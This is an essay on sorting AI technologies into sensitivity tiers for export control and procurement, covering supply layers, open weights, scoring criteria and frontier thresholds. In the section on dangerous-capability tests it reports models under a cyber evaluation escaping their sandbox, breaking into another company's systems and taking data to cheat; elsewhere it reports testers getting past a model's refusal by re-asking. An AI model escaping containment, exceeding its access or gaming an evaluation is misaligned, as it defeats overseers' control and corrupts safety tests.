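# Sorting AI technologies by strategic sensitivity: what governments can buy anywhere, and what needs protected, onshore or allied supply

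## What it means to sort AI into tiers

Sorting AI into tiers means dividing AI technologies into classes, or tiers, and giving each its own rules on who may use it, how the state protects it and where public bodies may buy it. Governments have long handled weapons and nuclear materials this way, and they have begun to do the same with AI because the term now covers products with very little in common. It includes translation tools sold by dozens of firms as well as a model that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the American developer Anthropic used to find critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government that guards translation tools as closely as that model burdens its economy for no benefit. If it treats the model like office software, it may give a rival a weapon, or build its defences on a service that someone else can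 withdraw.

A technology's strategic sensitivity determines its tier. Sensitivity here means how much a state would lose if an adversary obtained the technology or if the state lost access to it. To judge either loss, officials need to know what AI consists of and who controls each part.

### The layers of AI supply

Several firms, often in several countries, supply the parts of what a chatbot user sees as one product, and most of those firms could stop supplying them. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, repeats a common picture of AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. To work out who can cut a country off, it helps to set energy aside and split the models layer in two, because a user who holds a copy of a model is in a very different position from one who rents access.

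Chips are at the bottom. Developers need specialised processors both to train a model and to run it once trained (inference). *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces the supply of these processors through a few firms that cannot replace one another. ASML of the Netherlands has a unique position in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan is central to advanced manufacturing, a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory, and Nvidia of the United States designs the leading processors. A government with authority over any of these firms can refuse it permission to export. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that American controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. An export ban works slowly, however, because it blocks new and replacement chips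 but the chips a country has already installed keep running.

Data centres and cloud services come next. A cloud company runs buildings full of chips and rents out their use. It can close a customer's account, and a government with authority over the company can order it to, even if the data centre is on the customer's own soil. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably read that promise as an admission that the companies' technical safeguards leave customers exposed to American law. An onshore location alone therefore gives a customer little assurance of continued access. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* points out that people use "compute sovereignty" for control over the territory where a data centre stands, for the nationality of its owner and for the nationality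 of its chip supplier. Here, "onshore supply" means AI that runs inside the country, whoever owns the machines.

The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Most customers never hold the weights and instead send requests over the internet to the developer or a licensed host, which runs the model and returns the answer. This remote access is the easiest layer to cut, because the developer can end it at once and a government can order the developer to do so. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, recounts how Anthropic suspended two models for all its customers in June 2026 after an American export order. A shortage of computing capacity can also shut out new customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing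 the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its capacity.

The top tier is applications, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's fraud detector. Their vendors can withhold updates or change how the product behaves, and an application also inherits the weaknesses of the tiers beneath it. For example, a British hospital may buy from a British vendor that rents an American model on an American cloud. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, compares such arrangements with the vaccine shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic, when having a domestic manufacturer gave Britain some protection against other countries' export restrictions. An outsider can disrupt an AI service "remotely and instantly", in the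 brief's words, whereas physical goods have to be stopped at a border.

### Open and closed weights

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and gives customers access only through an interface it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a fair account of the trade-offs between the two.

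An open-weight model gives its user independence from the developer. The user doesn't have to send data back to the developer and can adapt the model to a particular task, and the developer cannot alter or retire the user's copy. Open-weight models are often cheaper too. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on test tasks that both models solved every time.

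When a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently gives up control of the model, and so does any government that might have put pressure on the developer. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to copies that strangers run on their own machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests survives the release in principle, but someone with the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers didn't need to, because when V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times. For a state that sorts AI into tiers, releasing weights is therefore nearly irreversible. Officials can tighten the rules on a closed model later, whereas with an open one they can still regulate firms and users at home but cannot take the capability back from anyone who has downloaded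 it.

Being able to download a model does not mean being able to run it, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the public download page for the company's newest open model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT Home, 问舟 (2026) calculated that the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far more than a single machine with consumer graphics cards can handle. A ministry that switches to such a model escapes the developer's control but still needs a data centre and a supplier willing to sell it chips.

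### Current and frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence at a given date. Current AI means AI whose level of capability is already widely sold or free to download, so restricting one supplier does little to keep that capability from a rival, who can go to another. The number of customers is a poor guide to which tier a model belongs in, because a model can have millions of users and still be frontier AI if only one firm can supply anything as good.

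Both classes are advancing quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on an index that puts models of different dates on one scale. Ergo scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had been the first publicly available model to reach, 175 days earlier. In less than six months, a level of general ability that one company had rented out became available for anyone to download. By early December, however, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro closed its gap faster than Ergo, matching Fable 5.1 after 64 days.

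Raschka's figures cover general ability in publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag can be longer in fields that worry security officials. *Open-weight models*, a running record by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag at four months for general ability in May 2026 and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities that October. In July, AISI had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

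An average lag can also hide a wide gap on one skill. Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by 95 days on Raschka's general measure. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American assessment that tested it on 41 tasks drawn from recent flaws in a piece of browser software. It did not reach the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of them. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so on about twenty. Kimi K3 was near enough to current AI for drafting or programming, but well short of the frontier for this sort of attack. It therefore makes more sense to assign tiers to capabilities than to whole models, and any numerical threshold a government adopts will need a date on it.

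### Two decisions under one word

"Tiering" covers two decisions that officials often make in different ministries. Outward tiering determines who may obtain a capability that the state, or a firm under its authority, already holds. Its instruments include export controls, which require permission to transfer listed goods, software or technology abroad, and managed access, which limits a restricted model to vetted users. Inward tiering determines where the state may obtain what it needs: from any seller on the world market, from suppliers in allied countries, or from suppliers at home. In *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), the UK Government combined both in one priority, promising to keep sensitive technology out of "hostile hands" and to retain critical capabilities in the country.

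The outward and inward decisions belong together in a strategy, but they require different evidence. An official making the outward decision asks what an adversary could do with the technology and whether the adversary could get it elsewhere. An official making the inward decision asks what would stop working at home if the supplier left and how long a replacement would take. A technology can score high on one test and low on the other.

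| | No foreign supplier can cut off something vital | A foreign supplier can cut off something vital |
|---|---|---|
| **An adversary would gain much by obtaining it** | *Outward only:* the weights of a home-grown model with exceptional hacking ability | *Both directions:* advanced AI chips, for the United States |
| **An adversary would gain little by obtaining it** | *Neither:* a drafting assistant that runs on any of several open-weight models | *Inward only:* hospital diagnostic software from a single foreign provider |

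Advanced chips are the clearest case of sensitivity in both directions. Washington can keep them from rivals, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) emphasises that American firms rely heavily on Asia to manufacture and package them and to supply their memory. Buyers cannot quickly approve a new source when an old one fails. Rival states would learn little from the hospital software because they have diagnostic tools of their own. But ai@cam warns that if the National Health Service depended entirely on foreign providers for such systems, a disruption could affect millions of patients.

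The right cell for a technology also depends on which government is drawing up the table. An American model with exceptional hacking ability is an outward problem for Washington but an inward one for London or Tokyo, where defenders might come to rely on it without holding its weights.

Confusing the two decisions leads to the wrong remedies. Banning exports of the diagnostic software would reduce its makers' sales and leave the hospital no less exposed. Building a data centre at home protects a service against some kinds of interruption, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights stored there.

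### From export lists to "own, collaborate, access"

Outward sorting has the longer history. Export authorities keep lists of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses) and require a licence to send them to certain places. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates this work among its member states. The UK Government describes it as a politically binding regime that promotes openness about transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods. These lists help officials decide what may leave the country, but not what the country should make or buy.

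*Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, the UK Government's March 2021 review of security, defence and foreign policy, set out three choices for each important field of science and technology. To *own* is to lead a field "from discovery to large-scale manufacture and commercialisation". To *collaborate* is to earn a place in joint work by contributing something unique. To *access* is to acquire the technology from elsewhere through options, deals and relationships. Ministers were to concentrate first on fields that promised the greatest social and economic benefit or helped with pressing global problems, and then on fields where Britain could lead or where dependence on "non-allied sources of supply" carried unacceptable risk. The government later kept the three choices to guide its plans for each critical technology.

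The scheme is still right that to "own" a technology always involves some collaboration and some access. Its weakness is that it sorts whole fields. The review presented AI as a single case study, next to quantum computing and engineering biology, whereas a government in 2026 may sensibly access ordinary language models from anyone, collaborate with allies on testing frontier models and insist on owning the systems that handle its secrets. The Cambridge brief divides AI more finely, replacing the question of whether Britain should build its own large models with the question of which layers give it an advantage.

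### States with and without frontier developers

A government's share of this work depends on what its country makes. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems; CSET gives 75 per cent for the United States and 15 for China. A producer state faces both decisions in full. A dependent state has few frontier models to withhold, so its main concern is supply. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that its access is only a privilege, which the producing state can revoke within days, regardless of alliances. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

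The two labels fit models better than the rest of the supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea count as dependent by this definition, yet each has firms whose products the American industry needs, so each also has its own outward decisions to make. Most other countries combine domestic and foreign technology. India develops models for its own languages but runs much of its AI on American chips and cloud services. Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology while keeping control of governance, data and applications. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and considers it the norm. For governments that cannot build every layer, Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means using alliances and partnerships to reduce the risk at each layer.

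## Listing AI technologies and scoring their sensitivity

The outward and inward decisions both begin with an inventory of the AI technologies that matter to a country, with enough detail on each to judge how much harm its spread or loss would do. Officials cannot protect a technology that is missing from the inventory, and an entry that is too broad puts harmless products under the same rules as dangerous ones. So officials have to decide what counts as one item before they score anything.

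### What to count

Components such as chips, memory and data centres are the easiest to list. They have owners and sellers, so officials can count them and trace each one to the government that could stop its supply. But a list of components shows little about how they will be used, because the same processors can train a model that forecasts the weather or one that breaks into networks.

Listing models by name suits contracts and licences because each named model has a developer whom a government can hold to terms. But names go out of date quickly. Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about six months. A single name also covers skills of very different sensitivity, as Kimi K3's uneven results showed, and it doesn't specify whether a user rents access to the model or holds its weights.

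A capability is something that AI can do, such as finding flaws in software. An entry for a capability stays valid when a new version of a product comes out, and officials can use it to see when several products do the same job. Capabilities are harder to establish, because the result depends on the test, the tools around the model and the state of its safeguards, and customs officers can't detect them by inspecting a shipment.

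Datasets are easy to forget because few people think of them as AI technology. Yet a hospital system that can buy another model cannot buy a replacement for its patients' histories. Datasets are also hard to score because their sensitivity depends on what other data is available. Scans without names, for example, may be harmless until somebody matches them with an insurer's records.

Ministries usually know their own uses of AI best, and a list of those uses shows what would stop if a supplier left. But the list can hide a shared weakness, since a hospital, a tax office and a police force may report three unrelated uses that all depend on one model. It also doesn't show what an adversary would do with the same technology.

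A workable inventory therefore combines these units, with capabilities as the best choice for the main rows. Under each capability, officials can record the models that provide it, whether the country holds their weights or only rents access, the components and data they need, and the public services that rely on them. An irreplaceable dataset should have its own row. Every row needs a date and the name of whoever could cut off the supply.

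### The AI Agency Tool

*Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (Tech Policy Design Institute, 2026) presents the final version of an Australian think tank's AI Agency Tool, a public inventory of 103 capabilities with a method for scoring them. "Capability" here means anything a country might possess or do that bears on AI, from critical minerals to influence over international norms. The capabilities fall into six layers: infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance.

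For each capability, assessors gather evidence on how developed it is in their country and give it a maturity rating. They then give it a sovereignty rating, based on four elements of what the institute calls the sovereignty spectrum. *Access* concerns how well the country manages the international partnerships that supply the capability. *Control* is sovereign control in the traditional sense. *Choice* concerns resilience, and *leverage* concerns competitive advantage over other countries. Finally, the assessors consider how scarce the capability is worldwide and combine maturity, sovereignty and scarcity into an "agency score" that leads to a recommended action. Scarcity is included because a capability that few others have gives a country more to bargain with.

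Before settling the scores, the institute held workshops and ran an online survey, then published a draft with 101 capabilities in November 2025. ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, a notice from the Australian professional body for computing, lists ten questions on which the institute wanted comments by 15 December. These included whether the list had gaps, whether any rating was too high or too low, whether the draft had misjudged the scarcity of anything, and whether the scoring systems measured what they were meant to measure. In the accompanying survey form, *Have Your Say*, the institute asked respondents to deal with one capability at a time. It also invited groups that such exercises often miss, including First Nations peoples, people with disabilities and Australians whose first language is not English. More than 250 experts from government, industry, research and civil society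 contributed. Their help mattered because the institute had found little or no evidence for several capabilities in the draft. Informed opinion can fill such gaps, but scores that rest on it should be labelled as such.

Salivio (2026), in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*, reported that Australia's overall maturity was only "emerging", but that the assessors gave it very high agency in eight capabilities: critical minerals, computer vision, international influence, and five kinds of data (medical, geospatial, environmental, demographic and infrastructure). Australia had high agency in another 58 and low agency in two. The institute then compared these results with the government's National AI Plan. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, every significant commitment in the plan matched the evidence, but only two of the eight strongest capabilities, geospatial data and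 international influence, had such a commitment. The institute wanted ministers to address the other six next, along with gaps such as computing power for public-interest work.

Australia thus scored high or very high on 66 of 103 capabilities, although the same assessment found it had little competitive advantage in making AI chips or building frontier models. The total somewhat overstates Australia's position because it counts demographic data equally with the processors that analyse it. There was also no second country to compare it with. In *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, Razavi (2026) called Australia the first detailed case study for a method that any nation could apply. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) covers more countries in less detail, rating 12 countries and blocs on their autonomy and resilience in six segments of the supply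 chain. Its ratings allow comparison between countries but are too coarse to guide a purchasing rule.

The agency score also measures national advantage, whereas a tier depends on harm. Medical data is one of Australia's strengths, which is a good reason to invest in it, but the score doesn't help an official decide who may copy it. Similarly, low advantage in frontier models is a sound reason for Australia not to build one, but it doesn't measure how much the country would suffer if a foreign developer withdrew one, as Anthropic did in the same month that the institute published its results.

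Zoe Jay Hawkins, the institute's co-founder, would answer such threats by bargaining, for example using Australia's critical minerals to secure its supply of advanced chips. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* rejects that as a general answer because it considers agency that depends on bargaining only "managed dependency". The objection is strong for services that a supplier can end overnight, because withholding minerals would take far longer to hurt anyone. It is much weaker for the many capabilities that several countries could supply. To tell these cases apart, a government needs to score directly how much harm losing each technology would do and how easily it could be replaced.

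### What official lists cover, and what the law does with them

Several governments publish lists of critical technologies, and all the lists include AI. They differ a good deal in legal effect, and Australia's has almost none. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* (2023) names seven fields, and the department promises not to use it "to regulate or control the technologies". It is meant to guide investment, research priorities and international partnerships. The entry for AI gives three examples: machine learning, AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, and natural language processing. Almost every AI product would fit at least one of them.

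A field can be on the Australian list because the country has strengths in it, needs uninterrupted access to it, or must retain some capability in it or awareness of it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources doesn't say which of these reasons apply to each field, so a reader can't tell whether AI is listed as a strength to promote or a dependence to worry about. The earlier 2021 list was more specific and named 63 separate technologies, according to EX2's *Government consults on critical technology list*.

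The European Union and the United States also use their lists mainly for guidance, and neither list restricts sales by itself. In a nonbinding recommendation in October 2023, the European Commission named ten critical technology areas and asked member states to first assess the risks in four of them, including AI. The US National Science and Technology Council updated its list of critical and emerging technologies in February 2024. That list covers 18 areas and includes a warning not to treat it as a ranking for policy or funding.

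The two lists also define the scope of AI differently. The Commission's entry includes high-performance computing and cloud services alongside computer vision and language processing. The American entry divides AI into narrower parts, such as foundation models, reinforcement learning and methods for testing AI, and puts advanced computing in a separate area. Australia lists hardware accelerators under AI but semiconductors under advanced manufacturing. The number of "AI" entries is therefore not comparable across lists.

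Britain's list has legal force. Under the National Security and Investment Act, anyone who wants to acquire certain businesses in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, must notify the government. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* state that the buyer must also get approval before completing the deal. If AI is defined too loosely, ordinary companies have to file notices and wait for an answer, which takes up to 30 working days for most cleared deals.

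Businesses and their lawyers complained about this. In July 2025 the UK government had proposed to exempt firms that use "off the shelf" AI as an internal tool, but also to cover some additional kinds of AI development. Some of the 25 responses on AI objected that the proposed wording would still catch routine, low-risk activity. In its March 2026 reply, the government agreed to narrow the entry to businesses that create or modify AI systems themselves, which will exclude most that only use them. It also promised to exempt licensed third-party systems and certain routine modifications and tests. Some respondents had also wanted a threshold for computing power, but the government's changes did not include one.

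In the same document, ministers refused to narrow the entry for semiconductors because chips have both civil and military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. Treating AI and semiconductors differently is reasonable. Almost any company may now use AI, so a broad definition of it covers a large part of the economy, whereas comparatively few firms design or make chips.

Listing "AI" as a single item is therefore a minor fault in a guide for investors but a serious one in a law. A later government may attach legal duties to an advisory list that nobody drafted for that purpose. Australia's department has left room to revisit the role of its own list. Even from a precise legal list, investors can learn only which deals to report, not which ones the government will block. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* finds that British investors are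 unsure which capabilities ministers will decide the country must control. Published criteria for these decisions would reduce the uncertainty.

### Four criteria for scoring

Four criteria cover most of what a government needs to know about an item: the harm if an adversary has it, the harm if the country loses it, the number of substitutes, and the time needed to replace it. Officials can score the item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with 5 as the most sensitive. Written descriptions of the main points on the scale help different assessors score consistently.

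| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm if an adversary has it** | Adds nothing to what the adversary can already do | Serious damage to one sector | Deaths on a large scale, or lasting damage to national security |
| **Harm if we lose it** | Inconvenience | Serious disruption of one sector | Deaths on a large scale, or lasting damage to national security |
| **Substitutes** | Many, under several governments | Two or three | None |
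| **Time to replace** | Days | Months | Many years, or never |

The first criterion concerns *additional* harm, so a model that writes attack software scores low if an adversary can download an equally good one. A better model's score will fall as other developers catch up.

The other three criteria concern the country's own position. Harm from loss means the damage done while the item is missing. Officials should count as substitutes only sources that could fail independently, so three chatbots that run the same American model on the same American cloud count as one source. Time to replace runs from the day of the loss to the day the service works properly again, including time for buying, testing and staff retraining. A vendor's estimate of installation time will usually be too short to use for this criterion.

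### A worked example

Suppose a country is home to the developer of a frontier cyber model. The country's network defenders use the model every day through the developer's service. The developer stores the weights at several sites. Government offices also use an ordinary translation model, and a cloud company holds the only complete copy of a medical dataset that researchers spent decades collecting. The scores below are invented, but an official could defend each one.

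| Item | Adversary has it | We lose it | Substitutes | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier cyber model, used as a service | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Weights of the cyber model | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical dataset | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The cyber model is listed twice, as a service and as weights, because the two forms carry different risks. If an adversary gets into the service, the developer can monitor their use and close the account, so adversary access scores 3. For the weights it scores 5, because an adversary who had them could use the model without limit or supervision. Losing one copy of the weights would matter little, since the developer could restore it from another site. Losing the service would leave defenders without a tool they rely on, and perhaps only one rival product could replace it, after months of work to adopt it.

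Officials get a single figure for each item by multiplying its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding up the results. The weights reflect the government's priorities. The next table compares three sets of weights: 25 per cent for each criterion; 70 per cent for harm in an adversary's hands and 10 per cent for each of the others; and 70 per cent for harm from loss and 10 per cent for each of the others.

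| Item | Equal shares | Mostly adversary harm | Mostly harm from loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Frontier cyber model, used as a service | 3.75 | 3.3 | **4.5** |
| Weights of the cyber model | 2.5 | **4.0** | 2.2 |
| Medical dataset | **4.0** | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The top item changes with each choice of shares, even though the facts about the items stay the same. Only the translation model keeps its place, at the bottom. Equal shares serve an outward decision badly, despite looking neutral. They put the weights third, because the low score for how hard a lost copy is to restore offsets the high score for what a thief could do with a stolen one. A ministry that used this average to assign guards would put the wrong items ahead of the weights.

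Another defect of adding the scores is that it rewards rarity for its own sake. An obsolete archive that would harm nobody if it were stolen or lost (1 and 1) but that nobody could replace (5 and 5) would score 3.0 with equal shares, higher than the cyber model's weights.

Keeping the outward and inward scores separate avoids both problems. For the outward decision, officials can use the first criterion alone, since it already allows for what an adversary could get elsewhere. For the inward decision, they can multiply the harm from loss by the average of the scores for substitutes and replacement time. The cyber service gets 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 out of a possible 25, the medical dataset gets 3 × 5 = 15, the weights get 3 and the translation model gets 2. Multiplication makes sense because a loss does damage for as long as it lasts. It also gives a low score to anything whose loss would do little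 damage, however rare it is, so the obsolete archive falls to 5.

Scoring can also reveal cheap remedies. If the government kept a second complete copy of the medical dataset with another host, researchers could resume work within days. The score for replacement time would drop to 1 and the score for substitutes to 4, because a substitute would now exist, halving the inward score from 15 to 7.5. The outward score would stay at 3, or rise if the second host had poor security, because each extra copy gives a thief another target.

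### False precision and interested parties

These scores are less exact than they look. When adversary harm counts most, the medical dataset scores 3.4 and the cyber service 3.3, and raising the service's score for substitutes from 4 to 5 would produce a tie. Disagreement over adversary harm can change the total far more. If reasonable experts score the service anywhere from 2 to 4 on that criterion, its total ranges from 2.6, well below the dataset, to 4.0, equal to the model weights.

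Several assessors should therefore score each item separately and record the range before they discuss an average. Officials need to investigate the facts behind a disagreement only if the lowest and highest scores put the item in different tiers. Broad bands are better than decimals for the published results, and the Tech Policy Design Institute sensibly reported its findings as "very high", "high" and "low".

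The people who know most about an item often sell it. A domestic vendor gains if officials believe that losing a foreign product would be a disaster, while an exporter gains if officials believe that an adversary could buy the same thing anywhere. Australian technology companies made the first kind of case in October 2026, when they and AI experts told a Senate committee that the government should buy from local firms in the national interest, even if it had to bypass free trade agreements to do so (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They may be right about some products, but a company that would win the contract is a poor judge of whether the country needs the product.

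Officials who borrow a score or a recommendation should also know who paid for the research behind it. Brookings published its report recommending "managed interdependence" with the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose donors include Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All four benefit when governments keep buying from abroad. The publishers disclose the donations and state that the money did not influence the findings. ACS helped fund the draft of the AI Agency Tool and helped review it. These ties do not discredit either piece of work.

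Suppliers often have the only good information on substitutes and replacement times, so a government that excluded them altogether would lose too much. It can take facts from them and have people with no commercial interest score the harm. It can also check the facts by asking competitors, who will readily point out substitutes the incumbent left out, and by moving one small service to another supplier to see how long the change takes.

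## Drawing the line between current and frontier AI

Officials can rank technologies by score, but a company that has to obey a rule needs a line it can check its own model against. Lawmakers and developers draw that line using the computing power used in training, results on tests of dangerous skills, general ability, or comparison with models anyone can already download. Each method misclassifies some models, but the errors differ between methods, which is a good reason to use more than one.

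### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and requires large developers of such models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

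A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For each fragment of text (a token) the model learns from, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

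That is almost four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one. An inspector who doubts a developer's token count can check the resulting total against the hardware. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European line. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and regulate the model by mistake.

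The main weakness of a compute line is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public training methods with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the pairings. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing that the same result took in 2019. A model just under a fixed line would then improve each year as if its computing had nearly doubled. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European line, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

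By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, despite the modest training of its base model. Both laws count later rounds of training as well as the first, but neither counts the compute a model uses after training to work through a hard question, which can also improve its answers a good deal. Training compute is therefore an easy way to decide early which developers must come forward, but a poor measure of what their models can do.

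### Dangerous-capability tests

A more direct method is to test whether a model can do what officials fear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American group that evaluates AI, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for cyberattacks, automating AI research and help with biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

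The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sensibly requires developers that sign it to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This means the next threshold is set before a model reaches it.

The hard part of drawing the line is choosing what to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the harmful outcome and the person attempting it, listing what that person already has, and finding out which obstacle the model removes. Two biology studies it cites show how much the choice matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did practical work in a laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models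 made no significant difference to how many completed it. A government would therefore have restricted such models if it drew the line at written plans, but not if it drew it at laboratory work.

Cyber tests are more realistic because the whole attack takes place on computers. AISI, the British institute, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and records how far a model gets through an attack by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, announced the same month, was the second, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Completing an attack is a clearer threshold than a quiz score, although a simulation can't reproduce every obstacle an attacker would face.

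A test can prove that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one, because a poor result may only mean the testers didn't find the right approach. The model may also interfere with the test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was putting through a cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment, got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat. This made the evaluation results invalid, but the intrusion left little doubt that the models had the skills being tested.

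If a government publishes its test, developers can train their models for it, but if it keeps the test secret, as Washington does with its cyber benchmark, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. Any test also requires a model that already exists, so somebody could steal the weights before the results come in.

### General performance measures

A single exam won't identify frontier AI for long, though some governments will want one number for overall ability. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test released in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93. A threshold of 85 per cent would have separated frontier models from the rest in 2023, but it would have distinguished very little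 by 2025.

An index avoids this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154 on its Capabilities Index, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the frontier moves 20 points in a year, the seven-point range for Gemini 3 Pro covers about four months of progress. A regulator who had drawn the line at 155 could not have said with confidence which side that model was on.

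The choice of tests also affects where the line falls. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. Even two indexes from the same firm, Artificial Analysis, can rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that it scored 55 on the other index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

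General scores help track the pace of the field and identify models that deserve closer testing. They are too broad for a licensing decision that depends on a single skill.

### The perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward another general measure, which a developer can take partway through making a model. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning follows, and rewards the model for good outputs. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage and before the second. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

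loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss, which falls as prediction improves, on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

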